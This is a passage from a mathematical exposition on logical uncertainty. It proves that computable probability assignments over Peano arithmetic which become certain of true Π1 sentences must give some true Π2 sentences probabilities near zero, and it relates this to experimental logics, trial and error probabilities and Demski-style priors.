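If G is false, then from some stage on its probability never falls below some positive number. For particular numbers k and m, let F(k,m) be the sentence "P_n(G) ≥ 1/k for every n > m". For example, F(10,1000) means that after stage 1000 the probability of G is never below 0.1. A program can check F(k,m) one stage at a time, and a single later stage with a probability below 1/k would refute it, so F(k,m) is a Π1 sentence. PA proves that F(k,m) implies "not G", because F(k,m) contradicts the right-hand side of the equivalence.

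### The proof

Suppose that G is false. Then F(k,m) is true for some k and m, say for k = 10 and m = 1000.

1. F(10,1000) is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability tends to 1.
2. PA proves that F(10,1000) implies "not G", so the probability of "not G" tends to 1.
3. The probabilities of G and "not G" have a sum that tends to 1, so the probability of G tends to 0.
4. From some stage on, P_n(G) is therefore below 0.1. But F(10,1000) rules this out for every stage after 1000.

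The same contradiction arises for any other k and m, so G is true. The equivalence then implies that, for every k, G's probability falls below 1/k infinitely often.

When n is large and P_n(G) is close to 0, the probability of "not G" is close to 1. Since G is true, the predictor assigns a probability close to 1 to a false sentence at infinitely many stages, rather than just giving G an intermediate probability.

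We have just proved G, but PA cannot prove it. If it could, P_n(G) would tend to 1, because G would follow from any true Π1 sentence, such as "every number equals itself". PA can carry out our proof that G holds if the predictor satisfies the assumptions, so PA cannot prove that the predictor satisfies them.

Let A be the arithmetical sentence that expresses the four assumptions about this predictor. PA proves that A implies G. Suppose the predictor also satisfies P(A) ≤ P(G), up to an error that tends to 0. Then whenever the probability of G comes close to 0 at a late stage, so does the probability of A. The predictor therefore repeatedly assigns A a probability close to 0, even though it satisfies the assumptions that A expresses.

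### A predictor that satisfies the assumptions

The theorem would be empty if no predictor satisfied all four assumptions. One that does works as follows. We list all sentences as φ1, φ2, φ3, and so on. At stage n, the predictor looks for a way to label the first r sentences "true" or "false" such that

- every Π1 sentence among them with no counterexample below n has the label "true", and
- no proof of at most n symbols derives a contradiction from PA and the labels.

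It takes the largest r up to n for which this is possible and uses the first such labelling it finds. Sentences labelled "true" get probability 1, those labelled "false" get 0, and those further down the list get 1/2. Each stage is a finite search, so a program can carry it out.

To check the assumptions, consider the first 100 sentences. Once n is large enough, every false Π1 sentence among them has a counterexample below n. From then on, the correct labelling of these 100 sentences meets both conditions, so the predictor always labels at least 100 sentences. It must label the true Π1 sentences "true", though it need not label every sentence correctly. If PA proves that φ5 implies φ9, then for large enough n the second condition rules out labelling φ5 "true" and φ9 "false". In the same way, the predictor eventually gives opposite labels to any sentence and its negation. The argument works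 for any other number in place of 100.

Since this predictor satisfies the assumptions, the sentence G constructed for it is true, and the predictor labels G "false" at infinitely many stages.

### Fixed thresholds and short sentences

We can simplify G by replacing the variable bound 1/k with a fixed number such as 1/10. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H that PA proves equivalent to "for every m there is an n > m with P_n(H) < 1/10". If H were false, then for some m the Π1 sentence "P_n(H) ≥ 1/10 for every n > m" would be true. The predictor would approach certainty of this sentence, and therefore of "not H", so P_n(H) would tend to 0, which contradicts the sentence. So H is true, and its probability is below 1/10 infinitely often.

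Suppose instead that P_n(H) were below 1/10 at every stage after some m. Then "P_n(H) < 1/10 for every n > m" would be a true Π1 sentence, and PA proves that it implies H. The probability of H would therefore tend to 1, contradicting the assumption. So P_n(H) is also at least 1/10 infinitely often, and if it has a limit, the limit is exactly 1/10.

For a threshold of one in a million, we get a different true sentence whose probability can only settle at one in a million. There is a true Π2 sentence like this for every threshold, however small, hence the "arbitrarily low" limiting probabilities in the abstract. The sentence G combines all the thresholds 1/k into one claim, so its probability can only settle at 0.

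Even if P_n(G) tends to 0, it cannot do so quickly. If P_n(G) were at most 1/n at every stage after some m, this would be a true Π1 sentence from which PA could derive G, and P_n(G) would tend to 1. So P_n(G) must exceed 1/n infinitely often. The same holds for 1/log n and any other computable bound that PA proves tends to 0.

The abstract also describes the sentences as short. H consists of a description of the predictor's program, a numeral for the threshold and a fixed amount of logical notation. Lowering the threshold changes only the numeral, and even 10^(−100) takes few symbols to write. So H is short if the predictor's program is short.

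A long true sentence can reasonably have a low probability because it combines many uncertain claims. Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1/2 to each of 20 undecided sentences and treats them as independent. Exactly one of the 2^20 conjunctions formed by choosing each sentence or its negation is true, and its probability is less than one in a million. The low probability of H does not come from multiplying many separate doubts in this way.

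Because the threshold is fixed, the argument also applies to predictors that are only nearly certain of the true Π1 sentences. Suppose a convergent predictor has a coherent limit and gives every true Π1 sentence a limit probability above 0.9. If H were false, "not H" would have a limit probability above 0.9, so H would have a limit probability below 0.1, which leads to the same contradiction as before. So every convergent predictor with a coherent limit gives some true Π1 sentence a limit probability of at most 0.9 or some true Π2 sentence a limit probability of at most 0.1. The same trade-off holds with 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.1.

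### What happens without each assumption

#### Computability

If P_n need not be computable, we can let P_n(φ) be 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one, at every stage. This assignment meets the other three assumptions without disbelieving any true sentence. The proof doesn't apply to it because using the diagonal lemma requires a formula of arithmetic that defines the probabilities, and by Tarski's theorem no such formula exists for this assignment.

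A halting oracle moves the problem up one level. If the program that computes P_n uses such an oracle, a formula can still define P_n, but "P_n(G) ≥ 1/k for every n > m" becomes a Π2 sentence and G becomes a Π3 sentence. The proof then shows that if such a predictor approaches certainty of every true Π2 sentence, it must give some true Π3 sentence probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Each stronger oracle in the tower moves the problem up another level.

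#### Certainty of true Π1 sentences

The infinite mixture of completions of PA is limit-computable and coherent, and it gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA. A convergent predictor with this mixture as its limit therefore gives no true sentence limit probability 0, but it never becomes certain of some true Π1 sentence about its own behaviour. Let G be the sentence constructed for this predictor. PA cannot refute G, because G would then have limit probability 0, which would make it true, and PA refutes no true sentence. G is therefore consistent with PA and has positive limit probability. This makes G false, so the floor sentence F(k,m) is true for some k and m. Since F(k,m) implies "not G", its limit probability is at most 1 − P_∞(G), which is less than 1.

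The proof applies the assumption only to sentences of the form F(k,m), all of which concern the predictor's own output. The proof would still work if Goldbach's conjecture were true and the predictor never approached certainty of it.

It is also possible to be certain of every instance of a universal sentence without being certain of the sentence itself. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) proposed a condition called uniform coherence, which applies to whole sequences of sentences, such as "PA is consistent on proofs of length up to n". PA proves each of these sentences, and uniform coherence requires their probabilities to tend to 1 as n grows. In a comment, a reader concluded that the condition implies certainty of all true sentences and must therefore lead to disbelief in some of them. Another commenter replied, and the reader agreed, that the probabilities of the instances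 can tend to 1 while the probability of the universal sentence stays below some number less than 1.

#### Belief in consequences

The instance-checking predictor approaches certainty of every true Π1 sentence, but its rules cover only the first level. If it gives probability 1/2 to everything more complex, then P_n(G) is always 1/2, so G is false and F(2,0) is true. The predictor checks F(2,0) stage by stage and approaches certainty of it. PA proves that F(2,0) implies "not G", but the probability of "not G" stays at 1/2. The predictor never disbelieves a true Π2 sentence, because it leaves every sentence above the first level at probability 1/2.

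#### Probabilities of a sentence and its negation

A predictor that gives every sentence probability 1 satisfies the other three assumptions without disbelieving any true sentence, though it also believes every false one. To rule out predictors like this, the proof only needs to assume that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to at most 1 in the limit.

The theorem would still apply to a measure of evidence that gives 0 to both φ and "not φ" when there is no evidence either way. If the value of "not G" tended to 1, the value of G would still have to tend to 0. But a low value for G could then simply mean that there is little evidence for G. If we assume that the sum of the two values tends to 1, a value near 0 for G implies confidence in "not G".

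### Consequences for priors that satisfy the Gaifman condition

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* proves that if an assignment P satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives a universal sentence positive probability, then the sentence's probability conditional on its first n instances tends to 1 as n grows. Suppose "for all x, ψ(x)" has probability p > 0. By the Gaifman condition, the probability of "ψ(0) and ... and ψ(n)" falls towards p as n grows. Since the universal sentence implies this conjunction, its probability conditional on the conjunction is p divided by the probability of the conjunction. This ratio tends to p/p = 1.

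Garrabrant and colleagues list computability as the first requirement for reasoning under logical uncertainty. They cite Sawin and Demski for the claim that the prior proposed by Hutter and his co-authors has no computable approximation, in the sense that no computable predictor converges to it.

The theorem rules out such an approximation for any coherent assignment over PA that satisfies the Gaifman condition. The approximating sequence would meet all four assumptions, because its limit would be coherent and assign probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. The sentence G constructed from it would then be true and have limit probability 0, but the Gaifman condition gives every true arithmetical sentence probability 1.

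Tarski's theorem already excludes these approximations, along with every other arithmetical definition of the assignment. Sawin and Demski's result also shows how to use the program for any proposed approximation to write down a particular Π2 sentence on which that approximation fails.

### Whether Gaifman and Snir had already proved it

In a 1982 paper, three decades before Sawin's result, Gaifman and Snir studied how the complexity of a prior relates to the hypotheses it can learn. Participants in an online discussion asked whether Sawin's result was a special case of Theorem 3.7 in that paper. Two of them thought it probably was not, though one of the two had read only part of the paper and expected another theorem in it might be relevant.

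Their reason was that Sawin's theorem is about probabilities that a program can compute or approximate, while no formula of arithmetic can define Gaifman and Snir's probabilities. This is a strong reason to treat the results as distinct. Gaifman and Snir's probabilities also equal 1 for every true Π2 sentence of pure arithmetic, so the conclusion of Sawin and Demski's theorem is false for them.

Gaifman and Snir found that simple priors must be dogmatic about some complex empirical hypotheses. Sawin and Demski found a similar failure within arithmetic.

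### The proof does not use convergence

The online version of the theorem is about approximable probabilities, which converge for every sentence, but the proof does not need convergence. It supposes that G is false, derives from the other assumptions that P_n(G) tends to 0, and reaches a contradiction. So G is true, but this implies only that P_n(G) comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. The probability may rise again between these stages, and a predictor that gives only the values 0 and 1 must switch between them forever. If P_n(G) were 0 at every stage after some m, PA could derive G from the true Π1 sentence stating this, and the probability of G would have to tend to 1.

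## Whether the probabilities settle down

No predictor that satisfies the four assumptions behind the sentence G can converge on every sentence, because for any such predictor we can construct a sentence R whose probability rises above 2/3 and falls below 1/3 infinitely often. If we instead require convergence and a coherent limit, some true Π1 sentences have limit probabilities as close to 0 as we like. Both results follow by standard methods. Montagna, Simi and Sorbi (1996), in *Logic and probabilistic systems*, proved closely related theorems about probabilities that change by trial and error.

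### A sentence whose probability never settles

Let P_n be a predictor that satisfies the four assumptions (about computability, true Π1 sentences, their consequences, and negations).

The sentence R will be about two bounds on its own probability. Let U(m) be the sentence "P_n(R) ≤ 2/3 for every n > m", and let L(m) be "P_n(R) ≥ 1/3 for every n > m". Both are Π1 sentences, because a program can check them one stage at a time. If U(m) is true, so is U(m + 1). We therefore say that the ceiling of 2/3 takes effect at the smallest m for which U(m) is true, and the floor of 1/3 at the smallest m for which L(m) is true. Either bound may never take effect.

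The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R for which PA proves

R if and only if there is an m such that U(m) is true and L(m') is false for every m' ≤ m.

So R is true exactly when the ceiling takes effect at some stage and the floor has not taken effect by then.

Suppose the ceiling takes effect at stage 500 and the floor takes effect later or never.

1. U(500) is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability tends to 1.
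2. The sentences L(0), ..., L(500) are all false, because P_n(R) is below 1/3 at some stage after 500. PA can reproduce the calculation for that stage, so PA refutes all of them.
3. PA therefore proves that U(500) implies R, and P_n(R) tends to 1.
4. But U(500) keeps P_n(R) at or below 2/3 from stage 501 on.

Suppose instead that the floor takes effect at stage 500 and the ceiling has not taken effect before then. Then U(0), ..., U(499) are false, and PA refutes them in the same way. No m below 500 can make R true, and L(500) rules out every m from 500 on. PA therefore proves that L(500) implies "not R". The probability of "not R" tends to 1, so P_n(R) tends to 0, which contradicts L(500).

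The same reasoning works for any other stage, so neither bound ever takes effect. P_n(R) is above 2/3 at infinitely many stages and below 1/3 at infinitely many others. Since R is true only if the ceiling takes effect, R is false. PA cannot prove that R is false, because P_n(R) would then tend to 0.

The probability of R swings because its own past values bear on whether R is true. While it is below 1/3, its most recent value above 2/3 came at an earlier stage than its most recent value below 1/3. So far the ceiling seems to have taken effect first, which would make R true. As more and more checks fail to refute the relevant sentence U(m), the probability of U(m) grows, and the probability of R has to rise with it. Once the probability of R passes 2/3, U(m) is refuted. Now the floor seems to have taken effect first, and the probability of R has to fall again. The proof sets no limit on how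 long a swing lasts, so the probability could stay near 0.9 for a billion stages before it drops.

### Wider swings and smoother predictors

A modified R makes the swings as wide as possible. We list all pairs (k,m) of positive whole numbers. If (k,m) is the jth pair, ceiling j is the sentence "P_n(R) ≤ 1 − 1/k for every n > m" and floor j is the sentence "P_n(R) ≥ 1/k for every n > m". We choose R to be equivalent to "for some j, ceiling j is true and floors 1 through j are all false".

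Suppose one of these bounds is true, and let j be the smallest number for which ceiling j or floor j is true. If floor j is true, PA proves that it implies "not R", and the probability of R tends to 0, contradicting floor j, which says that the probability stays above a positive number. If only ceiling j is true, PA proves that it implies R, and the probability tends to 1, contradicting ceiling j. So none of the bounds is true, and the probability of R comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

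The negation of R is then a true Π2 sentence whose probability also comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. The same is true of G, but the probability of G may settle at 0, while the probability of "not R" cannot settle at any value. For example, the predictor that labels sentences "true" or "false" must change its label for R infinitely often.

Averaging the probabilities over stages does not prevent swings. Let the new probability of a sentence at stage n be the average of P_1, ..., P_n. If P_n tends to 1 on a sentence, so do the averages. In particular, the averages tend to 1 on every true Π1 sentence and on everything PA derives from one, which is the only part of the third assumption that the proof uses. The same argument therefore applies to the averages, with a new sentence R that refers to them instead of to P_n. It also applies to any other computable way of smoothing the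 values that preserves these properties.

The online version of Sawin's theorem also assumes that the probabilities converge. No predictor can combine convergence with coherence and certainty of every true Π1 sentence, so this version is only vacuously true. The labelling predictor meets the other assumptions if convergence is dropped.

### Incompleteness one level up

R compares the stages at which two bounds take effect. Rosser used a similar device in 1936 to compare the lengths of proofs. Rosser's sentence is equivalent to "for every proof of this sentence there is a shorter refutation of it".

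The resemblance also gives another proof that no predictor with a coherent limit can both converge and approach certainty of every true Π1 sentence. Let T be the theory that consists of PA and all true Π1 sentences. A coherent limit that gives each of these sentences probability 1 puts all its weight on complete extensions of T. If the predictor converged, a program with a halting oracle could approximate the weights and use them to follow a path down the tree of theories. The program would decide a complete, consistent extension of T, which is impossible.

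Rosser's theorem rules out the corresponding program for PA when the program has no oracle. The proof depends on PA being able to prove the result of any finished computation. T can do the same for computations with a halting oracle, because their results can be stated as true Σ2 sentences and T proves every true Σ2 sentence. The theorem therefore also holds for T and programs with a halting oracle.

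### Convergent predictors fail on true Π1 sentences

Now suppose that P_n converges on every sentence and has a coherent limit P_∞. If the limit probability of the version of R with thresholds 2/3 and 1/3 is above 1/3, the floor takes effect at some stage, and otherwise the ceiling does. Either way, some true Π1 sentence has a limit probability of at most 2/3. This is no longer a contradiction, because we have not assumed that true Π1 sentences get probability 1.

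If the ceiling takes effect first, say at stage 500, PA proves that U(500) implies R. By coherence, P_∞(U(500)) is at most P_∞(R), which is at most 2/3. If the floor takes effect first, or at the same stage, PA proves that L(500) implies "not R". Since P_∞(R) is at least 1/3, P_∞("not R") is at most 2/3, and therefore so is P_∞(L(500)).

Let K1 be whichever of these true sentences we obtain. We can repeat the argument with probabilities conditional on K1:

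Q_n(φ) = P_n(φ and K1) / P_n(K1).

If P_∞(K1) is 0, then K1 is a true Π1 sentence with the lowest possible probability. Otherwise, we set Q_n to 0 at any stage where its denominator is 0, and Q_n is again a computable predictor that converges to a coherent limit. Mercier and colleagues likewise point out that a ratio of two limit-computable probabilities is limit-computable when the denominator is positive.

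Applying the argument to Q_n gives a true Π1 sentence K2 whose probability conditional on K1 is at most 2/3. The sentence "K1 and K2" therefore has limit probability at most 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. It is true, and PA proves it equivalent to a single Π1 sentence. In the same way, k rounds in total give a true Π1 sentence with limit probability at most (2/3)^k, which is below 1 per cent when k = 12.

Therefore, for every convergent predictor with a coherent limit and every ε > 0, some true Π1 sentence has a limit probability below ε. A predictor can still give every true sentence a positive probability, as the infinite mixture of completions does, but its probabilities for true Π1 sentences will get arbitrarily close to 0.

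The sentences in this proof are about the predictor's own behaviour. K1 is the claim that after a certain stage the probability of R never again crosses a particular bound, which is closely related to a rate of convergence. Mercier and colleagues contrast limit-computable probabilities with large-sample statistics, where there are theorems about how fast an estimate approaches its target. If a predictor converges to a coherent limit, no program can compute its rate of convergence, meaning a stage for each sentence after which the error stays below 1/100, another for 1/1000, and so on. Such a program would let us compute the limit, and no coherent assignment is computable.

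The theorem does not show that any particular familiar conjecture must get a low probability. We can make a convergent predictor certain of any set of true Π1 sentences that a program can list by adding the sentences to PA and building the mixture of completions from the larger theory. The predictor could then be certain of Con(PA), of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and so on through a computable list. A convergent predictor can also be certain of every sentence in some sets that no program can list. Godziszewski considers one such set, the Π1 sentences that PA + Con(PA) proves but PA does not. Adding all of them to PA has the same consequences as adding Con(PA) alone, so the same method works. In each case, some other true Π1 sentences still get arbitrarily low probabilities.

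### Theories that contain every true Π1 sentence

We can restate the result in terms of the tree of theories. A conjunction of finitely many true Π1 sentences is equivalent to a true Π1 sentence. As we conjoin all the true Π1 sentences one by one, the probability of the conjunction falls towards the total weight of the theories that contain them all. For a limit-computable coherent assignment, this total weight is 0.

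There is also a direct proof, which connects the result with earlier work on complete extensions of PA. Suppose the theories that contain every true Π1 sentence had total weight 0.2. Some finite conjunction K of true Π1 sentences would then have probability below 0.202. The conjunction of K with any other true Π1 sentence would still have probability at least 0.2, so conditional on K, every true Π1 sentence would have probability at least 0.2/0.202, or just over 0.99.

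Every theorem of T follows in PA from finitely many true Π1 sentences. So conditional on K, every theorem of T would have probability above 0.99, and every sentence T refutes would have probability below 0.01. A program with a halting oracle could approximate these conditional probabilities and so separate T's theorems from the sentences T refutes.

No such program exists. A diagonal argument shows that no program can separate PA's theorems from the sentences PA refutes. The argument also applies to T and programs with a halting oracle, because T can reproduce their finished computations. The weight therefore cannot be 0.2 or, by the same argument, any other positive number.

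*Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* (2022) dates the systematic study of how much computing power it takes to complete PA to a 1972 paper by Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare. One of their theorems, as stated in *The complexity of completions in partial combinatory algebra* (2023), is that an oracle can compute a complete extension of PA exactly when it can separate a pair of effectively inseparable listable sets. Effectively inseparable means, roughly, that a program can find a counterexample to any proposed way of separating the two sets. The sentences PA proves and those it refutes are such a pair. The direct proof uses the sentences T proves and those it refutes.

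Random choices do not help either. *Degrees of Randomized Computability* (2019) calls a collection of infinite sequences negligible if no probabilistic algorithm produces a member of it with positive probability. The collection of complete extensions of PA is negligible. Suppose a program that tosses coins had a 20 per cent chance of producing one. Then some finite series of opening tosses would raise its chance of success above 99 per cent. We could fix those tosses and, for each sentence, search through the possible continuations until 40 per cent of them agreed on "true" or on "false". This procedure would answer "true" to every theorem of PA and "false" to every sentence PA refutes, which no program can do.

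The opening tosses have the same role here as the conjunction K. A program with a halting oracle could also draw a theory at random according to the weights of a limit-computable assignment. At each fork, it would choose each continuation with probability proportional to that continuation's weight. The chance of drawing a theory that contains every true Π1 sentence is 0.

### Experimental logics

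Logicians studied a version of this problem without probabilities in the 1970s. In *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories*, Jeroslow (1975) considered theories that change by trial and error. Δ⁰₂ sets are the limit-computable sets. In Godziszewski's account, an experimental logic is a computable relation H(t,x,y), which holds when the system accepts the finite configuration y at time t as a justification of the formula x. The configuration might be a proof, or a convincing example that later turns out to be misleading.

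A formula is recurring if the system accepts some justification for it at infinitely many times. It is stable if the system accepts one particular justification for it at every time from some point on. The theorems of an experimental logic are its recurring formulas, and the logic is convergent if all of them are stable. The sets of theorems of convergent experimental logics are exactly the limit-computable sets.

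We can turn a predictor into an experimental logic by counting a probability above 0.9 as a justification. If the predictor approaches certainty about every true Π1 sentence and satisfies the other assumptions, the version of R whose probability swings most widely is recurring but not stable. The same is true of its negation, so the logic has two contradictory theorems.

Jeroslow proved that a consistent, convergent experimental logic cannot have all true Π1 sentences among its theorems if it contains the theorems of PA and everything that follows from its own theorems. To prove this, suppose that it does, and let D be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "D is not recurring".

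- If D is recurring, it is stable, so there are a time t and a configuration y such that the system accepts y as a justification of D at every time from t on. This is a true Π1 sentence and hence a theorem. It implies that D is recurring, so "not D" is a theorem too, and the logic is inconsistent.
- If D is not recurring, there is a time t after which the system accepts no justification of D. This too is a true Π1 sentence and hence a theorem. It implies D, so D is a theorem and therefore recurring after all.

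If a convergent predictor's coherent limit uses only the values 0 and 1, then by Jeroslow's theorem some true Π1 sentence gets probability 0. If the limit can also take intermediate values, the argument about K1 and K2 shows that some true Π1 sentences get arbitrarily low probabilities.

Roberto Magari introduced dialectical systems, a related approach, in the same period. In these systems, an idealised mathematician adopts proposed axioms in a fixed order and withdraws a proposal when it leads to a contradiction. The Lindenbaum construction by computable guesses works in much the same way. *Trial and error mathematics* (2018) adds a mechanism for revising axioms and uses such systems to produce increasingly complicated limit-computable completions of theories. In 1977, Petr Hájek extended the study of experimental logics to theories with Π3 definitions.

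### Probabilities revised by trial and error

Montagna and colleagues combined this tradition with probability, following Magari's ideas. Their trial and error probabilistic functions are probability measures that change over time, defined on the sentences of arithmetic. A sentence has a limit probability if its probabilities settle, but they do not have to settle for every sentence.

For sentences whose probabilities do not settle, *Logic and probabilistic systems* defines two bounds. The inner probability of φ is the supremum of the rationals q such that the probability of φ is eventually at least q. The outer probability is the infimum of the rationals q such that the probability of φ is eventually at most q. If the two bounds agree, their common value is the limit probability. For a predictor that satisfies the four assumptions, the version of R with the widest swings has inner probability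 0 and outer probability 1.

The article also treats these bounds without reference to any sequence of measures. A probabilistic system is a pair of relations between sentences and rational numbers that obey axioms for "eventually at most q" and "eventually at least q". Every trial and error probabilistic function generates such a system, but not every system comes from one. However, if the inner and outer probabilities agree for every sentence, the common values are the limit of some trial and error probabilistic function.

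Montagna and colleagues show that the set of sentences with limit probability 1 always has a Π3 definition. A sentence is in the set if for every k there is an m such that for every n > m its probability at stage n is at least 1 − 1/k. They also show that the set can be Π3-complete, meaning that a program can translate any Π3 question into a question about membership in it.

A predictor's set of sentences with limiting probability 1 can be Π3-complete, the most complex case, only if its probabilities for some other sentences never converge. If they converged for every sentence, a halting oracle could approximate each limit to any accuracy, so "the limit is 1" would be a Π2 condition, and a Π3-complete set has no Π2 definition.

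Montagna and colleagues construct a function that gives limit probability 1 to every true Σ2 sentence, and they prove that no function does so for every true Π2 sentence. Both results are consistent with the argument about R. Every true Σ2 sentence follows in PA from a true Π1 sentence, so a predictor that satisfies the four assumptions, such as the labelling predictor, approaches certainty of all true Σ2 sentences. But every Π1 sentence is also equivalent to a Π2 sentence with an idle quantifier, so a predictor certain in the limit of every true Π2 sentence would also be certain in the limit of every true Π1 sentence. If it also met the other assumptions, its probability for the true Π2 sentence "not R" could not settle.

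They also prove that for every k > 0 some true Π3 sentence has a limit probability below 1/2^k. If a predictor converges to a coherent limit, some true Π1 sentence already has a limit probability this low, and adding unused quantifiers turns it into a Π3 sentence. If a predictor approaches certainty of every true Π1 sentence, lowering the threshold in the sentence H gives a true Π2 sentence whose probability falls below 1/2^k infinitely often.

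### Why no assignment is better on every truth

*Logic and probabilistic systems* proves that, under reasonable conditions, no probabilistic system can be improved by raising the probabilities of some true sentences without lowering those of any others. An improved system would have inner and outer probabilities at least as high as the original's for every true sentence, and a strictly higher limit probability for at least one.

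The proof is short for convergent predictors with coherent limits. Suppose a second predictor improves on the first and raises the limit probability of a true sentence φ from 0.3 to 0.5. Let σ be any other arithmetical sentence. For both predictors, the limit probability of φ is the sum of the limit probabilities of "φ and σ" and "φ and not σ". Exactly one of these two conjunctions is true.

The false conjunction cannot have a higher probability in the second predictor, because its negation is true and would then have a lower one. The true conjunction must therefore account for at least the whole increase of 0.2. So "φ and σ" rises by at least 0.2 if σ is true and does not rise if σ is false, and we could find out whether any given σ is true by comparing the two predictors on "φ and σ". Since formulas of arithmetic define both limits, a formula expressing this comparison would define arithmetical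 truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

The proof uses only coherence and the existence of defining formulas, so it also covers assignments that require oracles stronger than a halting oracle to compute. If one definable coherent assignment gives some true sentence a higher probability than another does, it gives some other true sentence a lower probability.

Conditioning on a true sentence can also lower the probability of another true sentence. Suppose a true sentence K has probability 0.5, and another true sentence χ has probability 0.1 conditional on K. The true sentence "not K, or χ" then has probability 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, but only 0.1 conditional on K. For a convergent predictor with a coherent limit, there is always a true sentence like χ, because the predictor's probabilities conditional on K also come arbitrarily close to 0 on true Π1 sentences.

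### Which true sentences each requirement covers

In the table, a predictor covers a level if every true sentence of that level has limit probability 1, and a logic covers a level if every such sentence is a theorem.

| Requirement kept | Level covered | Level at which some true sentence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence on every sentence and a coherent limit | Σ1, and any chosen listable set of true Π1 sentences | Π1: limit probabilities come arbitrarily close to 0 |
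| Certainty of every true Π1 sentence, with the other three assumptions | Π1 and Σ2 | Π2: the probability of "not R" never settles |
| Convergence and certainty of every true Π1 sentence, with 1/2 for everything above the first level | Π1 and Σ1 | Σ2 and Π2: sentences that are not also of the first level stay at 1/2, so the limit is not coherent |
| Jeroslow: a consistent, convergent logic that contains PA and all consequences of its theorems | Σ1 | Π1: some true sentence is not a theorem |
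| Montagna and colleagues: measures that change by trial and error and need not converge | Σ2, for some functions | Π2: no function gives all true sentences limit probability 1 |
| Coherence and the Gaifman condition | every level | none, but no formula of arithmetic defines the probabilities |

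## Priors built by sampling sentences or programs

The infinite mixture of completions gives every true sentence a positive probability, but the exact probabilities depend on the order in which we list the sentences. From 2012 on, several researchers looked for less arbitrary values. Most of them used a random process to generate a complete theory and defined a sentence's probability as its chance of belonging to that theory.

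### Demski's random theories

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) builds a theory by drawing random sentences one at a time. On each draw, every sentence φ has a fixed positive probability μ(φ), generally smaller for longer sentences. The process keeps a sentence if it is consistent with those already kept, discards it otherwise, and continues forever. P(φ) is the probability that the process eventually keeps φ. Demski starts with no axioms, but we can start with those of PA to make P coherent over PA.

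With probability 1, the resulting theory is complete and consistent. As long as the theory so far is consistent with both φ and "not φ", each draw has a positive chance of producing one of them and so deciding φ. If the theory comes to imply φ without containing it, adding φ cannot cause a contradiction, so the process keeps φ the next time it is drawn. P therefore puts all its weight on complete consistent theories, which makes it coherent.

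Now let φ be a true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove, such as Con(PA). Its negation is consistent with PA, so the process keeps "not φ" if that comes up first. If the very first draw is "not φ" with probability 1/1000, φ is missing from at least one theory in a thousand, and P(φ) cannot exceed 0.999. By the same reasoning, P(φ) is at least μ(φ). Every sentence that PA leaves undecided therefore satisfies

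μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(not φ).

These bounds make the prior non-dogmatic. They are usually far apart, so the probability of Con(PA) may be well below its upper bound. Checking whether more numbers encode a proof of 0 = 1 does not raise this probability, because the result of each check is a theorem of PA and so has probability 1 from the start.

Deciding whether to keep a sentence requires a halting oracle, but Demski shows how to approximate P without one. In round t, a program draws sentences as before but spends only time t looking for a contradiction after each draw. The round ends when the list contains φ or "not φ". Since every contradiction can be found in finite time, overlooked contradictions become rarer as t grows, and the proportion of rounds that end with φ tends to P(φ). Calculating the probabilities of the draws instead of sampling gives a convergent predictor whose limit is P.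 The limit of every such predictor assigns arbitrarily low probabilities to some true Π1 sentences, so P does too. This is consistent with the lower bound μ(φ), which tends to 0 along any list of all sentences.

### Programs that print theories

In a later version, the process draws programs instead of sentences. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues feed random bits to a universal machine, which can run any program encoded in its input. The machine prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. The process adds the entire list if it is consistent with the theory so far, and otherwise discards the entire list.

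A string of random bits begins with a given k-bit program with probability 2^(−k). If that program prints only φ, and PA does not refute φ, then P(φ) is at least 2^(−k). A sentence with a billion symbols can have a fairly high lower bound if its symbols follow a simple pattern, because a short program can print it. If φ is a true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove, then PA does not refute "not φ", so P("not φ") again has a positive lower bound and P(φ) is below 1.

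A single program can also print infinitely many sentences. The standard example in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* is a program that prints PA's axioms, so even a process that starts with no axioms has a positive chance of adopting PA in one draw. No program could print exactly the true Π1 sentences, because we could then decide which programs halt.

The program-sampling prior may have trouble with frequencies. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* considers a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time. If we add the results of the first 1,000 tosses to the base theory and run the process, few of the programs that predict every toss survive. Each toss carries about 0.88 bits of information, so the programs that predict all 1,000 correctly have a combined weight of roughly 2^(−880).

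Other programs make no predictions about the first 1,000 tosses and start with toss 1,001. Specifying that starting point takes only about 20 bits, so these programs have far more weight, and the observed tosses cannot refute any of them. Their predictions need not match the 30 per cent frequency. The post calls its argument a sketch and leaves open whether programs that predict some of the earlier tosses could correct the result. The argument is also weaker for ordinary conditioning on the tosses, because if the first program makes no predictions about them, later draws must produce the observed results, which is also very unlikely.

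### Confirming universal claims

In his paper, Demski concedes that under his prior, seeing more and more instances of a universal claim does not drive its probability to 1. We can see why by adding a predicate for "is white" to the language of arithmetic and letting the numbers stand for swans. Consider the sentence

"exactly one swan is not white, and its number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1".

This sentence is consistent with PA because the negation of Con(PA) is consistent with PA. For each standard number, PA proves that it encodes no such proof, so the sentence implies that swan 0 is white, that swan 1 is white, and so on. But the sentence contradicts "all swans are white". Suppose the prior gives the sentence probability 0.01. Observing white swans cannot lower this probability, since the sentence implies each observation. However many white swans we see, the probability of "all swans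 are white" stays at or below 0.99. The same argument applies to every non-dogmatic coherent prior over PA with this predicate, including the program-sampling version.

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* points out that the Gaifman condition is incompatible with giving positive probability to every sentence that has a model. Hutter and his co-authors keep the Gaifman condition and require positive probability only for sentences that hold in some "separating" interpretation, where any two different functions differ on some object that the language can name. For arithmetic, we can use interpretations over the standard numbers, which gives the sentence about the one non-white swan probability 0.

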